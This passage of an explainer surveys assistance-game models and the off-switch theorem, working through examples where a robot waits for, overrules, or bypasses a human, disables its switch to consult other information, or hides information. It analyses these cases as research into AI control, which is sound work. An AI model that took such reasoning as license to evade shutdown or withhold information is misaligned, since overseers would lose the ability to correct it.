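So a machine can have no objective except a person's preferences, be uncertain about them, learn about them only from her behavior, and still do the opposite of what she wants. All three principles hold in that case, but none of them specifies how to interpret her behavior. In CIRL, the interpretation comes from the assumption that the two players have coordinated in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding an optimal pair of policies is not the same as solving the game for a robot that has to work with a real person, and they call it "clearly infeasible in reality" to program both players with a coordinated policy. Engineers can program only the robot, but the paper suggests that the calculated policies might help train people to be better teachers.

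## Which other models keep the same principles?

CIRL assumes that the human and the robot have coordinated in advance, but the three principles don't require this. Researchers have built models without this auxiliary assumption, and have also dropped most of the others, usually one or two at a time. These models are all called *assistance games*, games in which a machine must help a person whose preferences it does not fully know. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training such assistants at a much larger scale, traces assistance games to both CIRL and an older model in which only the machine thinks strategically.

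### A human who ignores the assistant

That older model is the hidden-goal Markov decision process of Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. A person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook, and then takes turns with an assistant. The assistant sees the state of the world and her actions, but not her goal. All rewards are defined from her point of view. Her policy is a fixed part of the model, so the assistant treats her as part of the environment. The policy gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. It need not be optimal, and it does not depend on what the assistant believes.

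All three principles hold in this model. The assistant's only reward is that of the person it helps. It starts with probabilities over her goals and learns from what she does. She never teaches it, but the two also don't need to agree on a code for interpreting her actions. However, the assistant needs an accurate model of her habits. Fern and colleagues have it first assume that she is close to rational, then correct that assumption as it watches her.

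Finding the assistant's best policy is very hard in general, so they also study a simpler version. Before each of her moves, the assistant offers to help with one action. If the action suits her goal, she accepts and the assistant scores a point. If not, she does what she would have done anyway and loses nothing. A good rule is to consider the goals that are still possible and offer the action that suits those with the largest total prior probability.

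Under this rule, every refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose she refuses A and does B. If the goals that A suits held at least half of the remaining probability, her refusal rules them all out. If they held less than half, so did the goals that B suits, because otherwise the assistant would have offered B, and only goals that B suits can survive. With eight equally likely dishes, the assistant can therefore make at most three wrong offers. In general, the expected number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the prior, a measure of how uncertain it is. If the assistant's prior differs from the true frequencies of the goals, the bound grows with the difference and becomes infinite if the prior rules out a goal that people have.

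Fern and colleagues tested the full model on 12 computer science graduate students, who prepared eight recipes in a simulated kitchen. The assistant cut the number of actions they took by 54 or 64 percent, depending on how it planned. The students could see the assistant's actions on the screen and may have adapted to them, so its model of the students was probably not quite right, but it was still useful.

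### Humans who teach and robots that expect it

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) keeps CIRL's teaching but drops its assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Its model is also meant to work without prior coordination between the human and the robot. The human chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the reward the team can expect after that action, given the robot's current beliefs, and β measures how reliably she picks the best action. Since Q includes the benefit of a better-informed robot, she tends to choose informative actions, which makes her *pedagogic*. The robot is *pragmatic* because it interprets her actions on the assumption that she is considering what it will conclude from them. As in the paperclip game, her choices and its interpretation depend on each other, so the algorithm searches for a point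 at which the two agree.

In one example, the human wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A person who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the robot infers that she wants soup. In simulations with four recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), human-robot pairs that reasoned this way made the right dish 97 percent of the time. Plain IRL, with a human who acted as an expert, succeeded 46 percent of the time. With a very unreliable human (β = 1), both methods did badly, at 29 and 24 percent respectively.

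The three principles also hold here, but the coordination problem remains. Fisac and colleagues note that a code like the reversed one in the paperclip game can still be an equilibrium. They suggest that people will settle on the obvious convention and leave open how a robot could do the same.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Lazarski and Fisac proposed choosing the convention by starting from how a person would act if she were working alone. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the last.

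Suppose she wants the wide shape, to which the robot gives a probability of only 0.2. She places her block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary IRL reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time:

P(wide | side) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot therefore puts the last block on top and finishes the tall shape. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape. She cannot get the wide shape whenever the robot's prior for it is below 1/3.

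Lazarski and Fisac's robot instead models a human who knows she is dealing with the IRL robot. If that human wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because this leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. Their robot therefore reaches the right answer after one move, as long as its prior does not rule out either shape. The argument requires the modeled IRL robot to make occasional mistakes. If it never did, then with a prior below 1/3 it would build the tall shape after either move, and the modeled human would have no reason to prefer one move.

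The theorem covers games with two properties. Each goal must have its own moves, which are best only for a human teaching that goal. The team must also be able to get as much reward with these moves as if the robot had known the goal from the start. In such games, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game. The algorithm checks both properties first, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and of each player's actions. The theorem assumes that the human knows her goal, that both players know the prior, and that both are perfectly rational in the limit. There must also be at least as many human moves as goals, which excludes the paperclip game, where Harriet has three moves and θ can take infinitely many values.

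Lazarski and Fisac call the robot corrigible because a human can steer it to any goal, whatever it believed at first. Earlier researchers had doubted that robots should assume people are teaching, since people may not be. They reply that a robot that expects teaching is more responsive to people even if its model of them is wrong. A wrong model can still cause more errors, as the block example shows. Suppose that one person in five wants the wide shape and that nobody teaches. The IRL robot always builds the tall shape, so it fails 20 percent of the time. The pragmatic robot gets every wide shape right but misreads half of the people who want the tall one, so it fails 40 percent of the time. Its users can learn to avoid the mistake by starting on top, whereas the IRL robot's users have no way to prevent its mistakes.

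### People who are still finding out what they like

In all of these models, the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. A *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and only the human sees the reward.

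Suppose a woman would enjoy 80 percent of lunches from one café and 50 percent from a second, but doesn't know this. She follows a simple rule called win-stay-lose-shift, asking for the same café after a good lunch and the other after a bad one. On her own, she would in the long run get 5/7 of her lunches from the better café and enjoy about 71 percent of all her lunches, with no further improvement. Now suppose a robot places the orders. If yesterday's lunch came from the first café, the robot can tell whether she liked it by whether she asks for that café again. Her requests reveal all her reactions, so the robot can use the best learning method available, just as it could if it observed her enjoyment directly.

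The paper's main result is that a robot helping a person who follows this rule can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the rewards directly. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the pair's average regret (the reward lost by not always pulling the best arm) was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to their approximate method of computing the robot's policy. A person who learns well alone is not necessarily the easiest to help, because the robot relies on what her choices reveal about the rewards.

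The result depends on the robot knowing her rule. When the robot assumed that she knew what she wanted and sometimes made mistakes, regret doubled, and help was worse than no help for four of the five kinds of simulated learner. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) relaxes this requirement by hiding both the person's biases and her rewards from the assistant, but that assistant only gives advice.

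The bandit model keeps all three principles, even though the woman could not state her preferences if the robot asked. It also shows that the principles contain little about obedience, since the robot may order from a café she did not name so that she can find out whether she likes it. When Chan and colleagues let the robot choose between acting and watching, it learned to try the arms for the human first, then watch what she chose, and finally pull the arm it judged best.

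### Evidence from before the robot arrived

A robot may also learn from what people did before it was there to watch them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn the vases that an alien might find on people's tables into an algorithm. Their robot enters a room where a woman named Alice has been active for some time. For each candidate θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the room it sees:

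p(room | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), over every past that ends in this room

It then picks the θ that makes the room's observed state most likely. If Alice had not minded breaking the vase in the middle of the floor, many of her likely routes would have broken it, so the intact vase is evidence that she cares about keeping it whole.

They tested the algorithm in small grid worlds, where the robot's instructions left out something that Alice wanted. The robot walked around the vase. It found two apples in a basket and went on picking apples, though it had no instructions. It saw that a battery was missing and a toy train was running, and put in the next battery when the train needed it. Two rival methods that penalize change also avoided the vase, but neither picked apples.

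The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot could then learn nothing about her from the vase's survival, and broke it. A robot that did not know where Alice had started did better, because some of the routes it considered passed the vase. Shah and colleagues also point out that the method would miss people's preference for oxygen in the air, because nothing people did put it there. The robot also needs to know how the world works and which features of it might matter. A follow-up paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), replaced the hand-written features with learned ones, and its algorithm reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot.

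The original algorithm fits the third principle well but not the other two. It keeps only the most likely θ, adds a task reward that somebody has specified, and maximizes the sum, so the robot has a fixed objective by the time it acts, as in the standard model. A version that kept the whole posterior over θ was noisier and slower. A game that satisfies all three principles could use the same evidence, since CIRL's P₀ already allows the starting state to depend on θ.

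*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models side effects in a setting where the human will eventually state her whole reward function in a single turn. Until then, the robot has to balance the reward it expects now against its ability to serve whatever she turns out to want.

### Several people, with reasons to mislead

With more than one person, the players can no longer all share one payoff. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that maximizes the sum of several people's rewards, while each person maximizes only her own. Unlike in CIRL, the players would disagree even if they all had complete information, and people may gain by misleading the robot.

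Suppose a robot sets the temperature of a house to the average of what two housemates demonstrate. One wants 20 degrees and the other 22. If both are honest, they get 21. If the second turns the dial to 24, she gets the 22 she wants. In a later version of the paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that a person can quickly compute how to exaggerate in this way against a common IRL method. They also apply Allan Gibbard's 1978 theorem about voting. It shows that if a procedure gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it must restrict the result to two options, let one person choose, or pick at random between procedures of these two kinds.

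They propose learning from behavior that has consequences for the person herself. Suppose there are three voters and three options, with ties broken at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she votes dishonestly. Now suppose she votes for an option by carrying it out herself, and gets its value in addition to the value of the winner. An honest vote is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a dishonest one 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80, so she votes honestly. Over all possible values, the share of voters with a reason to be strategic falls from 1/3 to 1/9, and it falls to zero if people care enough about their own work compared with what the robot does later.

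Even if people choose honestly, the robot doesn't learn enough about what they want. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it for herself. A robot that sees only their favorites can't tell that the middle option is a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues design a procedure that rewards a person only for options she hasn't chosen before, so that she reveals her whole ranking. The robot still doesn't learn how strongly she feels, and the procedure guarantees only that the total will be within a certain factor of the best possible, a factor that grows with the number of options.

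The second and third principles apply to this model unchanged. The first still needs a rule for combining people's preferences. Summing them is one of several options, and Fickinger and colleagues also mention maximizing the reward of whoever is worst off. To make a sum meaningful, their first version assumes that each person's values add up to the same total, so a person who cares intensely about the outcome counts no more than one who hardly cares.

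### When each side sees only part of the world

CIRL also assumes that θ is the only thing hidden from either player. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, including Russell, drop this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024). They find that an assistant whose only aim is the human's may still have to hide information from her.

In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a programmer asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant can see that some versions won't work with her other software, but she can't. If it cannot send her a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. She assumes the shortened list is complete and chooses well. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies involves hiding information in this way. This is unnecessary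 if the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't, or if it can freely tell her everything it knows. If she knows the assistant's policy, she even learns more from the short list than from a full one, because she can infer which versions are compatible.

The assistant may also interfere for two less comfortable reasons. If she always picks what she likes best at the moment, it may show her a false choice to find out what she prefers. If she makes random errors, it may simplify the information she sees. For example, two settings of a command might differ in value by either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual shows her which is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. Under the choice rule that Fisac and colleagues use, with β = 1, her average gain over the worse setting is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because the manual leads to more mistakes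 when the difference is small.

All three principles hold in these games, so they do not guarantee that a machine will be candid. Solutions are also much harder to compute without full observability, because the problem no longer reduces to a single-agent POMDP. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removes full observability from a game about switching a robot off.

### What the models have in common

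In all of these games, the robot has no payoff of its own, doesn't fully know what people want, and learns about it from what they do. The third principle doesn't specify how preferences produce behavior, so each model adds its own rule. The programmer picks the best item on the list, the woman at lunch changes cafés after a bad meal, and Alice walks around what she values. Even the assistants that learn this rule have to start with some assumption about it.

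The models share the three principles but differ in how many people there are, whether they know their own preferences, what each side can see and whether anyone is trying to teach. The players' behavior depends on these differences and doesn't follow from the three principles alone. The human teaches in CIRL, ignores the assistant in Fern and colleagues' model and exaggerates her preferences when she has to share the robot. The robot may wait for her, overrule her or withhold information from her.

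## What does the off-switch theorem prove, and how far can its assumptions be relaxed?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls the off switch the core of the problem of controlling intelligent machines. If people can switch a machine off, they may be able to control it in other ways too. In *Scientific American*, he argued that a robot built on his first two principles would let people switch it off. The robot benefits from being switched off because a person will press the switch to stop it from doing something she doesn't want. It therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, unlike the coffee-fetching robot, which had a reason to disable its switch.

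The argument also depends on the person pressing the switch when the robot is about to do something she doesn't want, and only then. None of the three principles includes this assumption, since the third leaves open how rational people are.

### The game and the proof

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the argument into a theorem. A robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a human. She knows U, and the robot has only a prior for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

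- act at once, bypassing her, for a payoff of U
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0
- propose the action and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0

The human and the robot receive the same payoff, as in CIRL. But they don't need to agree beforehand on what the human's actions mean, because her two choices have fixed effects. Pressing the switch turns the robot off however either of them interprets it.

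If she is rational and knows her preferences, she lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. Whatever the value of U, this is at least as much as the robot would get by acting (U) or by switching itself off (0). The expected value of waiting is therefore at least as high as that of either alternative, which completes the proof.

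The size of the advantage is also easy to find. Let U⁺ be the gain from the action if it is good and 0 otherwise, and let U⁻ be the size of the loss if it is bad and 0 otherwise. The three options are then worth:

- acting: E[U⁺] − E[U⁻]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[U⁺]

Waiting beats acting by E[U⁻], the expected losses the human prevents, and it beats switching off by E[U⁺], the expected gains she allows. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both quantities are positive and waiting is strictly best.

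Russell claims in slides that the robot has a "positive incentive" to allow itself to be switched off, while *If We Succeed* claims only a "nonnegative" one. The weaker claim holds for any prior. The stronger one fails if the robot is sure that the action is good, because waiting then gains it nothing. The second principle doesn't rule out such certainty, since a robot can be sure that it should book a hotel for someone while unsure whether the hotel is worth 5 or 50 to them.

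In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of Robbie deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Harriet. Robbie's prior for the hotel's value to her is uniform from −40 to +60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10, and switching himself off has a value of 0. If he asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she likes the hotel, in which case its average value is 30. Otherwise she refuses and the value is 0, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once because Harriet can refuse a bad hotel, which has a 40 percent chance and would bring an average loss of 20.

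Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with lightning, which might also switch a robot off. Lightning that stopped Robbie 40 percent of the time would reduce the value of the booking from 10 to 6. Harriet also stops him 40 percent of the time, but she raises the value to 18 because she stops only the bad bookings. In earlier work, Soares and colleagues (2015) added terms to a robot's utility function to make it accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this could, at best, make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

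### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability e, however good or bad the hotel is. She lets through only a share 1 − e of the gains, and she also lets through a share e of the losses:

value of waiting = (1 − e) × 18 − e × 8 = 18 − 26e

Booking at once is still worth 10. Robbie therefore does at least as well by waiting only if e is at most 8/26, or about 31 percent. The same steps work for any prior under which acting is better than switching off:

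(1 − e)E[U⁺] − eE[U⁻] ≥ E[U⁺] − E[U⁻]

e ≤ E[U⁻] / (E[U⁺] + E[U⁻])

The 31 percent figure and this derivation are new, unpublished calculations. The formula gives the losses as a share of everything at stake, so a robot that expects few losses will put up with few mistakes. (If switching off is better than acting, E[U⁺] replaces E[U⁻] on top.)

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considered a more confident Robbie, whose prior runs from −10 to +90.

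| | Prior from −40 to +60 | Prior from −10 to +90 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Harriet likes the hotel | 60% | 90% |
| Expected gains, E[U⁺] | 18 | 40.5 |
| Expected losses, E[U⁻] | 8 | 0.5 |
| Value of booking at once | 10 | 40 |
| Value of waiting if she never errs | 18 | 40.5 |
| Highest error rate at which Robbie waits | 31% | 1.2% |

The more confident Robbie can tolerate only about 1/25 as much error from Harriet, because she can save him only half a point on average, and he loses 45 points each time she refuses a good hotel by mistake.

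Her mistakes need not be equally common for good and bad hotels. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for this and shows that five numbers determine the robot's choice. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probabilities that the human chooses correctly when it is good and when it is bad.

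In the hotel example, Robbie can gain by bypassing Harriet if she is too cautious, but not if she is too trusting. If she approves some bad hotels but never refuses a good one, he never loses by waiting, since he would have booked those bad hotels anyway. Suppose instead that she refuses some good hotels but never approves a bad one. With Russell's prior, Robbie will then wait only if she refuses at most 8/18 of the good ones, or about 44 percent.

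Mistakes also do less harm if they are rare when much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the human allow the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β makes Harriet less reliable here, whereas in Fisac and colleagues' model it makes the human more reliable. In a new calculation for Russell's hotel example with β = 10, Harriet's overall error rate is about 14 percent. If that rate were the same for every hotel, her mistakes would reduce Robbie's expected payoff by about 3.6. They reduce it by only 1.5 because most of them concern hotels that she barely likes or dislikes.

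If the robot's prior is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

where π′(U) is the rate at which her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and a correction is any choice of hers that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if her corrections were as random as lightning. The first is what it gains because they aren't. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty, and disappears if the robot is certain. A robot that is certain of U will bypass anyone who might correct it by mistake.

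Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as the right outcome in some cases. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler couldn't tell whether something was wrong with its driving. They think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether a designer could compensate for human error by making the robot less sure of itself. They used a version of the game where the robot first gets a noisy estimate of what its customer wants. Making the robot treat the estimate as less reliable than it was strengthened its incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it also made the robot less useful, especially when it had several actions to choose from. The robot has to pick an action to propose before it can ask for permission, and a robot that ignores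 good evidence will often pick badly.

### When asking has a cost

The theorem assumes that asking Harriet does not reduce the value Robbie can expect. If asking reduces it by c, waiting is worth 18 − 26e − c with Russell's prior, where e is Harriet's error rate, and Robbie will ask only if c is at most 8 − 26e. Robbie will therefore accept a reduction of up to 8 if Harriet never errs, and up to 5.4 if she errs 10 percent of the time. The more confident Robbie will accept at most 0.5, even if she never errs.

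This need not conflict with the first principle, because Harriet's time is one of the things she cares about, and an assistant that interrupted her before every step would be of little use. But it narrows the theorem. If asking has no downside, any doubt about whether the action is good gives the robot a reason to wait for a rational human. If asking has even a small downside, the doubt must be large enough to justify it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* credits Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results require feedback to have no downside.

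The theorem also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. Suppose Robbie could learn exactly what Harriet thinks of the hotel from her old reviews. Disabling the switch and reading them would be worth 18 to him, while waiting for a Harriet who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 15.4. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why machines might resist human control, lists this assumption among the theorem's conditions, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

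### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The theorem assumes that the human knows everything that bears on the value of the action. In practice, the machine may have seen things that she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, lets each side hold private information and finds that the machine may then do better to act without waiting for her decision, even if she is perfectly rational.

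In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant to delete some files, and the assistant writes code to do it. The code is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and only the assistant can see which. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant can't see that. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
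|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

The assistant can run the code, discard it, or ask the user whether to run it, but it can't tell her which type of code it has written.

Suppose she can see only the first digit of her version number. If the assistant always asks, she agrees on version 2.0, where the code is worth 3, and refuses on the other two versions, where it is worth −0.75 on average. A third of systems run version 2.0, so the average payoff is 1, and no other pair of policies does better.

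Now suppose she can see the whole version number. If the assistant always asks, she will refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1 and 2.0, for an average of 7/6. The pair can do better if the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. Code A is then worth (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3 on average. With code B, she refuses on 1.0 and gains 3 on each of the other two versions, for an average of 2. The two types of code are equally likely, so the overall average is 4/3. The best assistant now asks her half as often, even though she has better information than before.

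Asking about code A was worthwhile when she couldn't tell versions 1.0 and 1.1 apart, because she would block it on both, where its payoffs add up to −1. Once she can tell them apart, she blocks it only on 1.0, where it would have been worth +1. She blocks it there because the code might be type B. In this example, she would make the same choices even if she inferred nothing from the assistant's asking, so the result doesn't depend on a prearranged signal between them.

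The paper also proves that making the *assistant* less informed can lead it to ask less often. The cases are simple when one side knows everything relevant that the other knows. If the user has all the assistant's relevant information, the assistant can always ask without losing anything. This case includes the original theorem. The assistant never needs to ask if it has all the user's relevant information.

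Communication has a similar effect. An assistant that can tell the user everything it has seen can always defer to her. In the example, one word, "A" or "B", would be enough. But the paper shows that an assistant limited to a fixed set of messages may defer less when a few more are added to the set. That limit matters for a machine that has seen far more than a person could read.

In all these cases, an assistant that doesn't ask still serves the user, because it raises their shared payoff. According to the paper, this is still worrying because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. The user may then want to stop an assistant that is maximizing the payoff correctly, but she won't get the chance.

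### A robot that learns before it asks

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that Wängberg and colleagues' version of the game doesn't really model the three principles, because the robot never learns the human's preferences. The criticism is fair, but it applies almost as much to the original game. In both, the only behavior the robot can observe is the human's final decision, so it learns nothing about her before it chooses whether to wait, and it has no choices left afterwards.

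Benavoli and colleagues also object that Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational human as trying to minimize her own utility. This objection is weaker, because a person with only two options can only make a mistake by picking the worse one, and the robot's calculation is the same whether she does so on purpose or by accident.

In their own model, which they first published earlier that year in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the human starts by sending the robot a message listing her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses this list to work out probabilities for her possible utility functions. It then considers replacing the status quo with a new option, and can make the change, keep the status quo or defer to her.

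She makes mistakes because she can't always tell similar options apart. If one option is better than another by d, she chooses it with probability Φ(d/(√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how bad she is at telling options apart. She picks at random between equally good options and almost never errs when the difference is large.

Benavoli and colleagues obtain much the same results as the original paper for a robot that has learned from behavior. If the human is rational, the robot never has a reason to avoid her supervision. If she makes mistakes, it will defer only if it is uncertain about her utility and the expected loss from her mistakes is smaller than the value of her corrections. The result also holds in a version where she may answer that she can't tell two options apart.

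Benavoli and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated utility function and 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that kept a range of possible utility functions did defer, and the approximation they used to calculate the probabilities made little difference. They conclude that designers should not rely on models that give only point predictions, such as standard neural networks.

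The robot with a single estimate behaved as the theory requires. It treats its estimate as the truth, so it expects that a person who might make a mistake can only make the outcome worse. In the simulations, a rough measure of uncertainty was enough to restore deference in some cases. If sending messages reduces utility, a robot without uncertainty will bypass even a perfectly rational human, because it can't learn anything new from her answer.

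Some choices that look like mistakes may not be. A person choosing between a well-paid job and an interesting one may find that neither is better overall. If she has to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will look irrational to a robot that assumes she can always rank her options. A robot that overestimates her error rate has less reason to defer to her, according to the threshold formula. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that two options are incomparable, which the usual method of collecting preferences for training language models doesn't allow.

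Benavoli and colleagues propose instead that shutdown commands take absolute priority over every other task, so that the robot obeys whether or not it is uncertain. This avoids the thresholds, but it is close to the hard-wired rule of obedience that Russell rejected.

### Deferring and learning

Neth argues that the theorem depends on strong assumptions about the robot as well as the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth questions whether real machines will meet these conditions, and whether the comparison is sound.

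Designers might want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when it lacks the evidence for exact ones. Either kind can have reason to refuse free information. The first, for example, may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a sophisticated machine should allow for some chance that it will update incorrectly. Neth points out that for any such chance, there is some situation where refusing free information maximizes expected utility.

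One of the paper's referees replied that if unusual decision rules are dangerous, designers should not use them. Neth answers that many people are sensitive to risk and may want their machines to be too. Faulty updating is harder to avoid, because no designer can promise perfect computation. But Neth shows only that such situations exist and does not estimate how often a robot would meet one.

Neth's other argument applies even to a perfectly Bayesian robot. In the original game, deferring to Harriet and learning from her lead to the same result, because her refusal proves that the hotel is bad. Once she can make mistakes, they come apart. Take the more confident Robbie and an error rate of 2 percent. If he hears a refusal, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she would in fact like the hotel:

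P(likes | refuses) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

Booking is then worth about 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5 ≈ 2.8, which is more than 0, so he books it anyway. Robbie is willing to hear what Harriet thinks, but not to let her answer decide whether he books.

A robot in this game that would otherwise act gains from letting the human decide exactly when it would obey her refusal after hearing it, because waiting leads to a different outcome from acting only if she refuses. Requiring the robot to ask before acting therefore adds nothing unless her refusal also physically stops it.

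Another referee objected that a robot which expects misleading answers is right not to defer. Neth agrees that this looks reasonable if the robot has a sensible prior. But people wanted machines to be uncertain about the reward function because nobody could write down the right one, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down. If deference depends on the prior, designers still face that problem. Neth adds that people often send misleading signals about their preferences, sometimes because they are deceiving themselves, so failures to defer may not be rare.

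Neth worries most about irreversible actions, and borrows an example from *Human Compatible*, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that was confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking. The threshold formula partly addresses this worry, because it depends on the size of the possible losses as well as their probability. Suppose a robot is 99 percent sure that a plan is worth +100. If it thinks the other 1 percent would mean a loss of 100, it will tolerate a human error rate of only 1 percent. If it thinks the loss would be 1,000, it will tolerate about 9 percent. A very confident robot may therefore still ask before doing something drastic, provided its prior gives some probability to the orange sky being a disaster.

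## When does a criticism of the model count against the principles?

Neth's objections, like most of the others so far, concern a theorem about a game. Such a theorem follows from the three principles together with auxiliary assumptions. If its conclusion is false of some machine, at least one of the principles or assumptions must be false of that machine too, but the failure alone doesn't identify which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point in 1906 about experiments in physics, which always test several hypotheses at once.

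The less plausible a part of the model was beforehand, the more of the blame it deserves for a failure. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure of a claim about the principles and 30 percent sure of an unrelated assumption about people, then learns that at least one is false. By Bayes' rule, the claim falls from 80 to 74 percent and the assumption from 30 to 8 percent. If the assumption had started at 95 percent, the claim would have fallen to 17 percent. A failure is therefore weak evidence against the principles when the model's other assumptions were doubtful from the start, as many of CIRL's are.

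The weight of a criticism also depends on what the critic has shown. If people aren't rational, the off-switch theorem doesn't apply to them, but a machine might still defer to them. A model in which all three principles hold and the machine still bypasses the human counts more heavily against the principles, because it proves that they don't guarantee deference on their own. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* presents such a model. Its user is perfectly rational and asking her carries no penalty, so human irrationality can't explain the result.

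### Three questions to ask of an assumption

Defenders can answer many criticisms of CIRL by replacing the criticized assumption. This reply fails if the principles entail the assumption, if the informal argument for the principles relies on it, or if no workable replacement exists.

A criticism of the model also counts against the principles if they entail the assumption it targets. CIRL, for example, adds up rewards over time. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says that researchers originally did this for mathematical convenience, and that Harriet might reasonably prefer a single moment worth 40 to five moments worth 10 each. An objection to adding up rewards therefore counts only against the model. But Russell defines preferences by a choice between two filmed lives, and he allows a person only to prefer one or be indifferent. The claim that some lives are incomparable contradicts that definition,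 so it also counts against the first principle as he explains it.

It is harder to show that no replacement exists. Every assistance game needs some rule for how preferences produce behavior. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that the most common rule treats people's mistakes as random noise, when people in fact misjudge probabilities and fear losses in systematic ways. A modeler can add those biases to the rule. The objection would count against the principles only if no rule could work, for instance because it is impossible to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make by observing their behavior.

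Neth raises a similar problem for the whole project of proving that machines are beneficial. The strong assumptions about machines and people that make interesting proofs possible may not hold for many real machines, while weaker assumptions hold more widely but allow us to prove little. He leaves open whether some assumptions are strong enough to prove something interesting and weak enough to hold for real machines. That is fair, since the failure of a few replacement assumptions doesn't show that every replacement will fail.

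| Assumption | Do the principles entail it? | Does the informal off-switch argument use it? | Is there a replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has no payoff of its own | Yes | Yes | Not without giving up the first principle |
| Preferences are a sum of rewards | No | No | Yes, a utility for whole futures |
| The human knows what she wants | No | Yes | Partly, in models where she is still learning |
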